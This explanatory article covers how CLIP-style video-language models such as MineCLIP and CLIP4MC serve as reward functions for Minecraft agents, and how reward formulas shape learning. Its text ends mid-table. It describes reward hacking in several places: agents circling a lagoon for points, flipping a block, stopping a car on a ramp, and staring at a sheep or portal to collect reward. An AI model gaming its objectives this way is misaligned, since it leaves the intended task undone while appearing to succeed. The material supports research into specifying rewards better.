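# Contrastive video-language models as reward functions for reinforcement learning

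## Rewards, contrastive models and Minecraft

A contrastive video-language model is a neural network that scores how well a video clip matches a piece of text. Researchers have used these scores as the reward in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to maximise reward. Someone describes the goal in a sentence, the model compares it with video of the agent's recent behaviour, and the agent trains on the resulting score. The best-known example is MineCLIP, a model trained on narrated YouTube videos of the game Minecraft, which Fan, Wang and colleagues introduced in *MineDojo* (2022). The approach is attractive because a sentence takes seconds to write, while a conventional reward must be programmed for every task, and for many tasks nobody knows what the program should compute. However, a clip can match a sentence quite well without showing the task completed.

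### The reinforcement-learning loop

Reinforcement learning runs as a loop between an agent and an environment, such as a game. The agent receives an observation, often an image of the screen, and chooses an action. The environment moves to a new state, and the reward function, a rule that gives the agent a number at each step, returns the reward for what just happened. The agent's policy is its mapping from observations to actions. Training adjusts the policy so that the total reward goes up. In *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues write this total, the return, as

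$$g = \sum_{t} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and the action at step $t$, $R$ is the reward function, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor that usually makes later rewards count for a little less.

In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a cleaning robot that might earn positive reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink and negative reward for breaking it. This reward is dense, meaning that the agent receives it on most steps and is guided along the way. A sparse reward would come only once the mug was in the sink. Sparse rewards are simpler to define but harder to learn from, because an agent that starts out acting more or less at random may never succeed even once.

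Some rewards are easy to program. A chess program can receive +1 for a win, and an arcade game already displays a score. Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021), in *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that the famous successes in Go, Dota and StarCraft all came in games where a program could compute the reward. Their competition instead asked for agents that carry out Minecraft tasks from a written description, with no reward function. One of its four tasks was to build a house in a village.

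*Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (2023) reprints the instructions for the 2022 edition, which show how much a reward for house-building would have to capture. The house should suit the style of the village and stand in an appropriate place. The builder must not harm the village, which rules out taking animals from existing pens, damaging houses or farms, and attacking villagers, but it may break blocks that it misplaced. It need not copy a neighbouring house exactly, and the organisers preferred slight deviations. A programmer could write a formula to count the blocks in a wall, but there is no obvious formula for "in the same style, but a bit different". The agent also has up to 14,400 steps in which it could do something the formula does not cover. *Retrospective on the 2021 BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) explains that the organisers chose such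 tasks to recreate real situations in which reward functions are "too hard to write down". Human raters compared videos of the agents instead.

How hard it is to specify a reward depends on the task, not on Minecraft itself. *BEDD* (2023), a later benchmark and dataset built on the competition, keeps the four tasks and adds one with a concrete reward function, obtaining a diamond shovel, so that researchers can test ideas quickly. The added task is hard, since it takes more steps than the older benchmark of obtaining a diamond, but success is easy to check.

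### Misspecification and reward hacking

The true reward measures what the designer wants. When it is impractical to compute, designers use a surrogate reward, which many authors call a "proxy". *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) applies the term "surrogate" to language model training. A physician's review of a drafted clinical note is expensive, so developers train against another language model's evaluation instead. With MineCLIP, the surrogate is a learned matching score.

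A surrogate reward is misspecified when it fails to match the true reward, whether or not any agent exploits the mismatch. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), defines this mismatch more precisely as a failure to rank outcomes in the same order as the true reward. An agent engages in reward hacking when it raises its surrogate reward without achieving the intended task.

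Suppose the task is to shear a sheep, and the surrogate gives a reward whenever a sheep is on the screen. This reward is misspecified because looking at a sheep earns as much as shearing one. The agent might still learn to shear, since shearing requires finding a sheep and walking up to it, but the reward would remain misspecified. If the agent instead learns to find a sheep and stare at it until time runs out, it has hacked the reward. A researcher can discover the misspecification by scoring a few recordings, but needs a trained agent to demonstrate the hacking.

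Agents have exploited hand-written rewards in several well-known cases. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), an agent trained on the score of the boat-racing game CoastRunners found a lagoon where it could circle forever, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared. It never finished the race but scored on average 20 percent more than human players. In *Specification gaming* (2020), Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues describe a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one. Its reward measured the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm flipped the block over. They add that a reward model learned from human feedback can also be misspecified, for instance because it generalises poorly.

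A misspecified reward does not always do damage. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, wrote nine flawed reward functions for four simulated environments and trained agents on each. The true reward fell in five of the nine cases. In one of these, agents controlling cars that were merging onto a highway were rewarded for average speed, although the true goal was a short commute. Small networks learned to merge, but larger ones stopped their car on the ramp, which kept highway traffic fast and left the stopped passengers stuck. In the Atari game Riverraid, larger networks did better on both the flawed reward and the true one. The same kind of flaw can therefore be harmless with a weak learner and harmful with a stronger one, or never matter much.

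There is a theoretical reason to expect that some opening exists in nearly every surrogate. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a pair of reward functions hackable if two policies exist that the pair ranks in opposite orders:

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

Here $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the expected returns under the two reward functions. For example, a robot's owner might value three clean rooms equally, while the robot's reward covers only the attic. The robot then gets more reward for cleaning the attic than for cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, but the owner prefers the second outcome. Skalse and colleagues proved that, if policies may choose actions at random with any probabilities, a surrogate is unhackable only if it ranks all policies as the true reward does or is constant. This standard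 is strict because a surrogate fails it if any change of policy would raise the surrogate return and lower the true return, whether or not training would ever make that change.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking in a way that is closer to how people choose proxies in practice. A reasonable proxy correlates with the true reward over the behaviour of some ordinary "base" policy, and hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the agent with less true reward than the base policy had. In the paper's traffic example, higher speed correlates with shorter commutes as long as cars drive the way people do. Similarly, a score learned from video may agree well with human judgement on recordings of ordinary play, but that agreement may not hold for an agent in training, which can behave very differently.

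The literature uses "reward hacking" loosely. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) applies the term to any situation in which the proxy greatly overestimates the true reward. This can happen without an agent exploiting the overestimate, so the definition describes misspecification.

### CLIP and the contrastive loss

MineCLIP descends from CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), a model for still images that Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. CLIP consists of two neural networks. An image encoder turns a picture into an embedding, which is a list of numbers, and a text encoder turns a sentence into another embedding of the same length. Because the lengths agree, one can treat the two lists as arrows in the same space and compare their directions. The matching score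 is the cosine of the angle between them, or cosine similarity:

$$s(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

These similarities mean nothing until the model is trained to match images with their captions. The model receives a batch of N images and their N captions and computes all N × N similarities. It then has to pick out the right caption for each image and the right image for each caption. According to OpenAI's *CLIP*, a summary for general readers, each image had 32,768 candidate texts, only one of which was its own.

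The loss, the quantity that training pushes down, belongs to a family called InfoNCE, after a loss that *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018) introduced. *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026) gives the version that uses cosine similarity as the score. For one example, the loss amounts to

$$L = -\log p_0, \qquad p_0 = \frac{e^{s_0/\tau}}{e^{s_0/\tau} + e^{s_1/\tau} + \dots + e^{s_K/\tau}}$$

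For CLIP, $s_0$ is the cosine similarity between an image and its own caption, and $s_1$ to $s_K$ are the similarities between that image and the other captions in the batch. The number $\tau$ is the temperature. CLIP computes this loss from images to captions and from captions to images, and averages the two.

The fraction $p_0$ is the probability that the model assigns to the correct caption. Dang and Edelkamp (2023), in *CLIP-Motion*, a study of robot rewards, give the same formula for reading probabilities out of a trained CLIP. Here it is at work on invented similarities between one picture and three captions, with a temperature of 0.1:

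| Caption | Similarity | Divided by 0.1 | Exponential | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a player shears a sheep" | 0.30 | 3 | 20.1 | 0.67 |
| "a sheep stands in a field" | 0.20 | 2 | 7.4 | 0.24 |
| "a player digs a hole" | 0.10 | 1 | 2.7 | 0.09 |

The exponentials add up to about 30.2, and dividing each by that sum gives the last column. If the first caption is correct, the loss is −log 0.67, or about 0.41. Training can lower this loss by raising the first similarity or by lowering the other two.

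The temperature sets how strongly a small lead in similarity raises a caption's probability. CLIP's training adjusts it along with the model's weights, starting from 0.07 and with a floor of 0.01. At 0.01, the same three similarities would give the first caption a probability above 0.9999. The loss depends only on the gaps between similarities, so 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60 produce exactly the probabilities in the table.

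A reward should measure whether a task was completed, but the contrastive loss only trains the model to tell captions apart. If the other captions in a batch are about caves, portals and swords, the presence of a sheep is enough to single out "a player shears a sheep", and the loss is already low before the model can distinguish shearing from standing nearby. Only captions that differ on that point push the model to learn it. More data would not change what the loss trains the model to estimate. The 2018 paper shows that the ideal InfoNCE score estimates how probable a sample is in its context divided by how probable it is in general. With captions, a perfectly trained model would therefore measure how much more often certain words accompany this kind of picture than pictures in general. This association can track success closely if people mostly say the words when the event is happening,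 but it depends on their habits of speech.

CLIP also has weaknesses that matter for some goals. OpenAI reports that CLIP did only slightly better than guessing at counting objects and at judging the distance to the nearest car in a photograph, and that it struggled to distinguish between car models or flower species. A goal like "build a house with two floors" depends on abilities like counting.

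Fan and colleagues want a learned reward to be high if the behaviour in the video faithfully follows the description, and low otherwise. They write that optimising InfoNCE can achieve this. Going by the loss alone, it can do so only as far as the training captions distinguish faithful behaviour from behaviour that merely looks related.

### Minecraft and the MineDojo tasks

Minecraft suits experiments of this kind because an agent can attempt thousands of different goals in one simulator, and a model can learn from people talking about those same goals. Players explore a generated three-dimensional world, dig up materials, craft tools, fight monsters and build whatever they like, and there is no particular reward to maximise or story to follow. The game has more than 100 million active players, who have published an enormous amount of video in which they explain aloud what they are doing.

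MineDojo, the framework that introduced MineCLIP, divides its tasks into two groups. For the 1,581 Programmatic tasks, a short program checks the state of the game and returns success or failure. This result serves directly as a sparse reward. The tasks cover surviving for a set number of days, harvesting materials, crafting a progression of tools, and combat. One example is "Find material and craft a gold pickaxe." Fan and colleagues supplied a hand-written dense reward for only a small subset, because writing careful dense rewards takes too much work.

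The 1,560 Creative tasks, which include racing on the back of a pig and building a haunted house that contains a zombie, have no automatic check. Fan and colleagues wrote 216 of them by hand, took 1,042 from YouTube tutorials and generated 302 with the language model GPT-3. A learned reward would be most useful for these tasks, but its mistakes on them are also the hardest to catch. After training an agent on a surrogate reward to craft a gold pickaxe, a researcher can look for the pickaxe in the game state. For the haunted house, someone has to watch the video and judge it, or trust a second learned score.

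## Training a reward model on narrated gameplay video

MineCLIP learned to match video with text from recordings of players talking while they play. The commentary served as the label, so Fan and colleagues could gather plenty of data without paying anyone to label it. Relying on commentary also limited what the model could learn, because a player's remarks are often a poor record of what is happening on the screen.

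### From YouTube to 640,000 pairs

YouTube's search interface caps the number of results, so Fan and colleagues searched for channels, using phrases such as "Minecraft Guide", and collected every video those channels had uploaded. They dropped any video that was age-restricted, ran for less than a minute, had fewer than 100 views or was not filed under Minecraft by its uploader. They kept videos with an English transcript, whether the uploader had supplied it or YouTube had generated it from the audio or translated it from another language. They then screened the titles and descriptions with a classifier for toxic language. More than 730,000 videos remained, totaling 33 years of footage and 2.2 billion words of transcript.

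Fan and colleagues trained MineCLIP on a small part of this. They compiled a list of Minecraft's creatures, blocks and items and searched the transcripts for those words until they had 640,000 matching segments. They extended each segment to a random length of 16 to 77 tokens (words or pieces of words), since CLIP's text encoder accepts at most 77. Then they cut a video clip of 8 to 16 seconds centred on a random moment in the segment. Together the clips last at most 119 days, or about one percent of the 33 years.

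A text segment and its clip overlap but may not cover the same stretch of time. The collection's totals suggest that players speak about 127 words a minute. At that rate, a segment of 77 tokens, or about 60 words, takes almost half a minute to say, while its clip lasts at most 16 seconds. The keywords also all name things, so a segment enters the training data because someone said "sheep", whether or not anyone sheared one.

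### Encoders and aggregator

The model receives 16 evenly spaced frames from each clip, so neighbouring frames are between half a second and a second apart. The image encoder, a vision transformer, processes each frame separately by dividing it into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and relating the squares to one another. At MineCLIP's resolution of 160 by 256 pixels, a frame contains 160 squares, which the encoder condenses into an embedding of 512 numbers. A temporal aggregator then combines the 16 frame embeddings into one embedding for the clip, and two small extra layers refine it. As in CLIP, the model compares the clip embedding with the text encoder's embedding of the transcript segment.

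Both encoders start with the weights of OpenAI's CLIP, and Fan and colleagues fine-tuned only the last two layers of each. This keeps what CLIP learned from photographs and captions in the earlier layers while adapting the model to the game's blocky graphics. The whole model has 150 million parameters.

Training used the same kind of contrastive loss as CLIP and went through the 640,000 pairs twice. Each of eight GPUs handled 64 pairs at a time, for a total of 512 pairs per update and about 2,500 updates. Each clip was therefore compared with at most 511 wrong transcripts, versus 32,767 wrong captions per image in CLIP's training. A smaller batch is less likely to contain similar transcripts, such as remarks about hunting a sheep and shearing a sheep, which help the model learn fine distinctions.

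Fan and colleagues built MineCLIP with two different aggregators. The simpler one averages the frame embeddings $f_1, \dots, f_{16}$:

$$v = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16} f_i$$

The average does not depend on the order of the frames, so shuffling them leaves $v$ unchanged. Clips of digging a hole and filling it in can contain the same frames in opposite order, and the averaging model would give both the same score for "dig a hole". The average still reflects that some frames showed flat ground and others a hole, but no later layer can recover which came first.

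The other aggregator is a two-layer transformer. It uses attention, which lets each frame's representation draw on those of the other frames, and it encodes the frames as a sequence, so its output can depend on their order. It is slower, but Fan and colleagues found that it generally produces a better reward. *VLM-AR3L* (2026) still uses it as one of its comparison rewards.

However, a model that can represent order will not necessarily learn to use it. Training teaches the model to use order only if doing so helps it identify the right transcript, and the objects in the picture are usually enough for that. The frame embeddings may also retain too little information about motion, because the image encoder condenses each frame before the aggregator compares them. In *CLIP4MC*, Ding, Luo and colleagues (2023) concluded from their experiments that a temporal transformer has difficulty learning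 motion from such embeddings. They added a separate motion encoder, which takes pairs of frames at several intervals and produces a second embedding for the clip. Their matching score is the average of the text embedding's cosine similarities to the ordinary video embedding and the motion embedding.

### What narration supervises

Players who narrate gameplay videos do more than describe the game. Guzdial, Shah and Riedl (2018), in *Towards Automated Let's Play Commentary*, analysed hours of Let's Plays, videos in which people play a game and talk to an audience. The most common remarks were reactions that described, explained or joked about events on screen. The next most common were true or invented stories about things outside the game. Some players spoke in character or whispered nonsense to relax their viewers. Players have to talk almost constantly to hold their audience, even when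 nothing is happening in the game.

Shah, Guzdial and Riedl (2019), in *Automated Let's Play Commentary*, studied Minecraft videos. They took three 25-minute videos, paired frames with the words spoken over them, and sorted the pairs into nine clusters. The most typical pair in the largest cluster has the words "now we'll build something later in the", so the speaker mentions building before it happens on screen. They also trained a small network to predict the commentary from a single frame. Its predictions had little to do with the frames, but with so little training data, it might have failed on better commentary too.

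Nobody has published a count of how many of MineCLIP's clips show what the player is talking about. The closest figure comes from instructional videos, where speech should match the picture more closely than in gameplay videos. *HowTo100M* (2019), which introduced a large collection of instructional videos, reports a manual check of 400 clips, 51 percent of which showed at least one object or action mentioned in the narration. *Learning Audio-Video Modalities from Image Captions* (2022) describes a dataset built by finding video clips to match written image captions. In 91 of 100 clips, at least one frame matched the caption, which is probably a stricter test than showing one of the things mentioned.

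Narration also does not always match what is on screen at the time. In *Temporal Alignment Networks for Long-term Video* (2022), human annotators marked some narrated sentences as impossible to align with any part of the video, and the speech did not always follow the order of events. *Video-Text Representation Learning via Differentiable Weak Temporal Alignment* (2022) reports narration that is out of sync with the video or unrelated to it.

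Even well-timed narration can be inadequate for training a reward model. *What You Say Is What You Show* (2023) distinguishes narration that is relevant to the picture from narration of an action that the picture shows. If a player talks about shearing while a sheep stands in view, the narration is relevant, but the video shows the action only once the player uses the shears. A reward for "shear a sheep" should depend on the shearing, yet MineCLIP's training treats a clip of either moment as a correct match.

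Players also have no reason to announce success. A player may be talking about something else while shearing a tenth sheep, or may say "shear" several times while repeatedly missing the sheep.

With enough data, some of this noise should cancel out. Players talk about dinner during all sorts of scenes, but they say "sheep" more often when sheep are on the screen, so the model can still learn what a sheep looks like. *Temporal Alignment Networks for Long-term Video* also shows that a model can learn from noisy narration. Its model trained on the HowTo100M narration and came close to human judgement about where each sentence belongs in a video. Consistent mismatches between speech and action do not cancel out, however. If players regularly talk about shearing while they look for a sheep, walk up to it and carry the wool home, the score for "shear a sheep" will rise during all of these activities.

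One solution is to write captions that describe the play. *CrafterDojo* (2025) does this for Crafter, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft, and uses the captions to train a contrastive model called C-CLIP. In a test with 61 possible captions, C-CLIP ranked the correct one in its top ten 95.92 percent of the time, compared with 28.31 percent for MineCLIP and about 16 percent for random guessing. This comparison is weak evidence about the effect of narration itself, because C-CLIP had trained on Crafter and on those same captions, while MineCLIP had not trained on the game. It does show that a contrastive model can learn to distinguish a few dozen events when the text reliably describes them.

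### CLIP4MC's audit and cleaning

Ding and colleagues wanted to train a better reward model on the same YouTube videos. *Reinforcement Learning Friendly Vision-Language Model for Minecraft* (Jiang, Yue and colleagues, 2024), a revised version of their work, keeps the name CLIP4MC but replaces the motion encoder with a different training method. Both groups had to build their own training set because MineDojo's code page offers only the larger collection from which the 640,000 clips came. Jiang and colleagues put this collection at 13.8 million clips.

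They found that most of the videos feature content that is no help in learning the basic concepts of the game. In other cases the topic was right, but the words did not fit the picture or came at the wrong time. They call the alignment of text and video "totally a catastrophe", though they illustrate it with examples and do not give a rate. Their cleaning has four steps:

1. They transcribed the audio again with Whisper, a speech recogniser from OpenAI, because YouTube's automatic transcripts contain errors, overlap in time and lack punctuation. A second program added punctuation, which gave them complete sentences.
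2. They searched for sentences containing MineDojo's keywords and kept text of 10 to 35 words. At the average speaking rate, 35 words take about 17 seconds, so the text roughly fits the 16-second clip that they cut around its midpoint.
3. They divided each clip into three parts wherever the content changed, for example where a player stops chopping a tree and switches items. MineCLIP scored each part against the text, and they kept the best match.
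4. From 1.28 million pairs they kept half. They preferred clips in which the object named in the text was visible and large, and filled any remaining places with the pairs that MineCLIP scored highest.

Jiang and colleagues tested how filtering the training data affects matching by training the same architecture on differently filtered datasets and having each model find the right text for a clip in a test set of 4,096 pairs. After training on a random sample of the original collection, the model ranked the right text first for 11.1 percent of clips. This rose to 12.7 percent when they cleaned the data and selected the final pairs by MineCLIP's score alone, and to 12.4 percent when they also selected for large objects. All three results are far above chance, but the gain from cleaning is small. Selecting for large objects as well nevertheless gave better results with agents than selecting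 by score alone, so a model that is better at retrieving text does not necessarily make a better reward.

The filter is also biased because it uses MineCLIP to select well-matched clips, so it may drop a clip that shows the right action if MineCLIP fails to recognise that action. Selecting for large, visible objects improves the match between "cow" and pictures of cows, but does not help distinguish milking a cow from standing beside one.

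### A high score whenever the cow is visible

Jiang and colleagues report that MineCLIP gives similarly high rewards whenever the target is in the picture, as would be expected if it had mainly learned which objects go with which words. Cai, Wang and colleagues had independently noticed a related problem in *Open-World Multi-Task Control Through Goal-Aware Representation Learning and Adaptive Horizon Prediction* (2023). In their experiments, the MineCLIP-based reward did not consistently rise as the agent approached its target, and they blamed this for the agent's failure to learn.

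The CLIP4MC measurements qualify this a little. Jiang and colleagues recorded 5,000 steps of an agent hunting a cow and compared the reward with the cow's estimated apparent size, using a logarithmic scale for size to bring out differences between small values. The correlation was 0.62 for the official MineCLIP, so its reward is far from flat. Part of this correlation could arise simply because a cow coming into view would raise both size and reward. Retraining MineCLIP on the cleaned data raised the correlation to 0.66, and CLIP4MC reached 0.81.

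The last figure shows that CLIP4MC's training succeeded in making the score follow the target's size, but not that the score follows progress on the task. The size estimates also come from a modified MineCLIP, so the three models are being compared with the output of a closely related model.

### Swapping clips according to the target's size

An agent needs to know whether it is making progress, but YouTube videos have no progress labels. Jiang and colleagues assumed that a player first explores, then approaches the target and then interacts with it, so being closer generally means being further along. The videos don't label distance either, but a target such as a cow looks bigger when it is closer, so its apparent size serves as a proxy for distance and therefore for task completion.

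To estimate size, they adapted MineCLIP's image encoder to produce an embedding for each 16-by-16 square instead of one for the whole frame. A square counts as "cow" if its similarity to that word exceeds both a threshold and its similarity to any other keyword. The program finds the largest connected group of such squares and uses the area of the rectangle around it as the estimated size.

Jiang and colleagues first tried giving a pair less weight in the loss if the target looked small. This did not work, because a small weight still pulls the clip and its text together, only more slowly. They decided to change the labels instead. For a transcript that mentions a cow, training goes as follows:

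1. Look up the share of the frame, $a$, that the cow occupies in the matching clip.
2. Compute the probability of a swap:

$$P_{\text{swap}} = 0.5 \times \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{a}{0.02}\right)$$

3. With this probability, exchange the matching clip for a random other clip in the batch. The loss then treats the random clip as the correct match and the real one as a mismatch.
4. Update the model with the usual contrastive loss.

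| Share of the frame | Probability of a swap |
|---|---|
| No cow detected | 0.50 |
| 0.5% | 0.375 |
| 1% | 0.25 |
| 1.5% | 0.125 |
| 2% or more | 0 |

The similarity score tends to rise as the cow takes up more of the frame. Training always pulls clips of a large cow towards the text, but it sometimes pushes clips of a distant cow away, so their similarity settles at a lower value.

Jiang and colleagues capped the swap probability at 0.5 so that the model could still recognise behaviour that involves no particular object. Even a clip with no detectable cow remains the correct match for its text at least half the time. The swaps are spread over all the other clips in the batch, so the real clip is still by far the most frequent partner for its text.

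The threshold, two percent of a 160-by-256 frame, is only about 29 by 29 pixels, slightly more than the area of three encoder patches. Once the target is larger than that, the swaps stop and training is the same as for MineCLIP. The new objective therefore trains the model to score a nearby cow above a distant one, but adds no training to distinguish an agent that milks the cow from one that stands in front of it.

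### Where size and progress come apart

A cow's apparent size indicates how close the agent is, but not whether the agent has milked it. The cow looks equally large just before and just after the agent uses the bucket, and also if the agent never uses it. In hunting, a killed cow disappears, so its apparent size falls to zero at the moment of success. Apparent size also depends on the animal and on where the agent is looking. A chicken looks smaller than a cow at the same distance, but the same threshold applies to both, and an adjacent cow is no longer in view when the agent turns its back.

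This imperfect reward can still help because it rises as an agent approaches a cow, which makes the agent more likely to reach the cow and discover that the bucket can collect milk. Jiang and colleagues also gave their agents a separate reward for completing the task, so the agents weren't rewarded only for getting close. With both rewards, agents trained with CLIP4MC hunted animals more successfully than those trained with MineCLIP.

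Jiang and colleagues expect the swaps to bring no benefit on the Creative tasks, which have no such success signal. They point out that target size is useless for "dig a hole", because there is no hole to measure until the agent has dug one. For these tasks, the model has to rely on what it learned from the narration.

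## Turning a matching score into a reward

MineCLIP gives each clip one score, but a reinforcement-learning agent maximises its total reward over an episode. The formula that turns scores into rewards affects what the agent learns, even when the model stays the same. An agent that shears a sheep quickly may receive less total reward than one that spends the episode looking at the sheep, because it is rewarded for fewer steps.

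### Cosine similarity and the goal-baseline projection

The simplest reward is the cosine similarity between the goal text and the current image. Rocamonde and colleagues used it with CLIP to train a simulated humanoid robot. The agent receives this reward at every step, which suits goals that require staying in a state. One task was kneeling, and a human rater counted an attempt as a success if the robot knelt for at least half of the steps.

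Giving a reward at every step causes trouble when the task is an event, such as shearing a sheep. Suppose the similarity to "shear a sheep" is 0.25 in an empty field and 0.30 with a sheep in view. An episode lasts 200 steps unless the agent shears the sheep, which ends it. An agent that stands in the empty field earns 50, while an agent that has the sheep in view from the start and shears it at step 20 earns only 6. The 0.25 common to both scenes is unrelated to the task, but it rewards the agent for prolonging the episode. If every episode had the same length, this constant would add the same amount to every total and do no harm. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) points out that adding a constant to all rewards can change the best policy when episodes can end in terminal states.

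Rocamonde and colleagues also tried to remove irrelevant information from the score. Their goal-baseline projection needs a second text that describes the scene without the goal, such as "a humanoid robot" for the goal "a humanoid robot kneeling". Let $\mathbf{g}$, $\mathbf{b}$ and $\mathbf{s}$ be the embeddings of the goal text, the baseline text and the current image, all scaled to length 1. The reward is

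$$R_{\text{reg}} = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \alpha\,\mathrm{proj}_L\,\mathbf{s} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{s} - \mathbf{g} \rVert^2$$

Here $L$ is the line through $\mathbf{b}$ and $\mathbf{g}$, and $\mathrm{proj}_L\,\mathbf{s}$ is the point on it closest to the image embedding. At $\alpha = 0$ the formula reduces to cosine similarity. At $\alpha = 1$ only the position along the line counts, and this position depends on the image only through the difference $\mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{s} - \mathbf{b}\cdot\mathbf{s}$. In Minecraft, with "a sheep" as the baseline for "shear a sheep", a change in the image that raised both similarities equally would then leave the reward unchanged.

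The direction from baseline to goal may miss something relevant, so Rocamonde and colleagues tune $\alpha$, usually between 0 and 1. The projection also does not remove the incentive to prolong an episode. If the two texts have a similarity of 0.9, an image that exactly matches the baseline still earns 0.9 per step at $\alpha = 1$, while a perfect match to the goal earns 1.

### Probability against negative prompts

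Fan and colleagues compare the goal with other task descriptions, called negative prompts. For "shear a sheep", their examples include "milk a cow", "hunt a sheep" and "hunt a cow". They convert the clip's similarities to all $N$ prompts, including the goal, into probabilities with the same calculation CLIP uses for captions. The goal's probability, $P$, rises when the clip matches the goal better or the other prompts worse. A clip that matches "shear a sheep" poorly can therefore still get a high $P$ if it matches the other prompts even more poorly.

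Fan and colleagues call the use of $P$ as the reward DIRECT-Naive. Their main formula, DIRECT, subtracts the probability of a random guess and replaces negative results with zero:

$$r = \max\left(P - \frac{1}{N},\, 0\right)$$

The cut-off is meant to keep highly uncertain estimates, those below chance level, from affecting the reward. It also means an agent looking at nothing relevant usually gets no reward.

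With five prompts, the subtraction is 0.2. Suppose $P$ is 0.6 whenever a sheep is in view, whether or not the agent is shearing it. DIRECT then gives a reward of 0.4 per step. Ignoring discounting for now, an agent that only keeps the sheep in view for all 200 steps earns 80, while one that shears it at step 20 earns 8 plus any bonus for success. Shearing at step 20 is therefore better only if the bonus exceeds 72. But an agent that waits until the last step to shear the sheep earns 80 plus the bonus, so without discounting, no bonus is large enough to make early shearing the best policy.

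Discounting helps because each step of delay reduces the value of the bonus, by one percent with the discount factor of 0.99 that Fan and colleagues used. Another step of staring adds about 0.4, so shearing immediately is the best policy once the bonus exceeds about 40.

For tasks with an automatic check, Fan and colleagues added a reward for success, which they describe only as binary. If that reward was 1, it was far too small to outweigh the reward for staring in this example. The hand-written rewards they used for comparison gave 200 for success. But even a large bonus affects an agent only once it has succeeded at least occasionally, and an agent that has learned to stare from a distance may never use the shears.

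Self-imitation, another part of the training method, could strengthen the habit of staring. Fan and colleagues periodically trained the agent to repeat its own actions from stored episodes. They stored every success and any failure whose total reward was far above the average of the stored episodes, but they replayed failures less often. Under DIRECT, a long episode of staring has a high total reward, so it could be stored even if it failed.

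### Choosing the negative prompts

The same clip can get very different rewards depending on what else is on the list. In the invented example below, the exponentials for a clip with a sheep in view are 12 for "shear a sheep", 5 for "hunt a sheep", and 1 each for "milk a cow", "hunt a cow" and "dig a hole". They add up to 20, so $P$ for "shear a sheep" is 12/20, the 0.6 used above.

| Prompts | P | 1/N | DIRECT per step |
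|---|---|---|---|
| The five above | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Without "hunt a sheep" | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| With "look at a sheep" added, exponential 12 | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| With 27 unrelated prompts added, exponential 1 each | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.22 |

Removing "hunt a sheep" raises the reward for looking at a sheep, because no other prompt on the list mentions one. Adding "look at a sheep" roughly halves the reward for looking, but this makes shearing relatively more attractive only if the model can distinguish shearing from looking. If "look at a sheep" matches the video just as well while the agent uses the shears, the reward for shearing falls by the same amount.

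The effect of unrelated prompts depends on the temperature. In the table, 27 of them lower the reward because their exponentials are small but noticeable. At a lower temperature, their exponentials could be close to zero. $P$ would then stay at 0.6 while the subtraction shrinks to 0.03, and DIRECT would rise to 0.57. *RL-GPT* (2024), a later Minecraft system, uses DIRECT with 31 negative prompts from MineDojo's task list. Its reward therefore becomes positive above a probability of about 3 percent, compared with 20 percent in the example with five prompts.

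### A reward of 0 or 1

Another way to stop an agent from collecting reward indefinitely is to pay it once. Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, compute the probability of the goal with an ordinary image-based CLIP model and compare it with a threshold $\beta$:

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } P > \beta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

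The episode ends as soon as the agent receives a reward of 1, or when time runs out. The agent therefore can't collect more reward by lingering, and discounting makes the reward worth more the sooner it arrives.

The agent hurries towards the first image that scores above the threshold $\beta$. If $P$ is 0.6 with a sheep in view and $\beta$ is 0.5, the agent gets the full reward for finding a sheep, and the episode ends before it can use the shears. Raising $\beta$ to 0.7 removes this false positive reward, but if shearing doesn't raise $P$ above 0.7, the agent never gets any reward. The reward is also sparse.

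Baumli and colleagues draw their negative prompts at random from tasks known to be possible in the environment. They keep these prompts fixed throughout training, because otherwise the same image could earn a reward of 1 at one time and 0 at another. The wording of the goal also affected performance when the task was to open apps on a simulated Android phone, where "Screenshot of [app] on Android" worked better than "Open the [app] app". They suspect that verbs like "open" help less because CLIP learned from image captions, and suggest describing what success looks like. A still image can show that an app is open, but it is harder to tell from a still image whether the agent has just sheared a sheep or the sheep was already shorn.

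### Staring and the DELTA reward

Fan and colleagues report that, in practice, using the raw probability as the reward can cause an agent to stare at the object of interest without moving closer and interacting with it. They describe this as a problem with static objects and give the example of "find a nether portal", a task in which the agent should approach a doorway to another dimension and go through it. This is a case of reward hacking, though they mention it only briefly and don't say how often it occurred.

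Their remedy, DELTA, pays for changes in the probability:

$$r_t = P_t - P_{t-1}$$

Over an episode the intermediate values cancel, and without discounting the total reward is the final $P$ minus the initial $P$. If $P$ starts at 0.2 and rises to 0.6 when a sheep comes into view, the agent receives 0.4, however long it keeps the sheep in view. If it looks away, it loses the 0.4, and looking back only restores it. The table compares the formulas for the 200-step episode without discounting, using the same invented scores.

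| Reward | Staring for 200 steps | Shearing at step 20, before the bonus | Bonus needed to beat staring |
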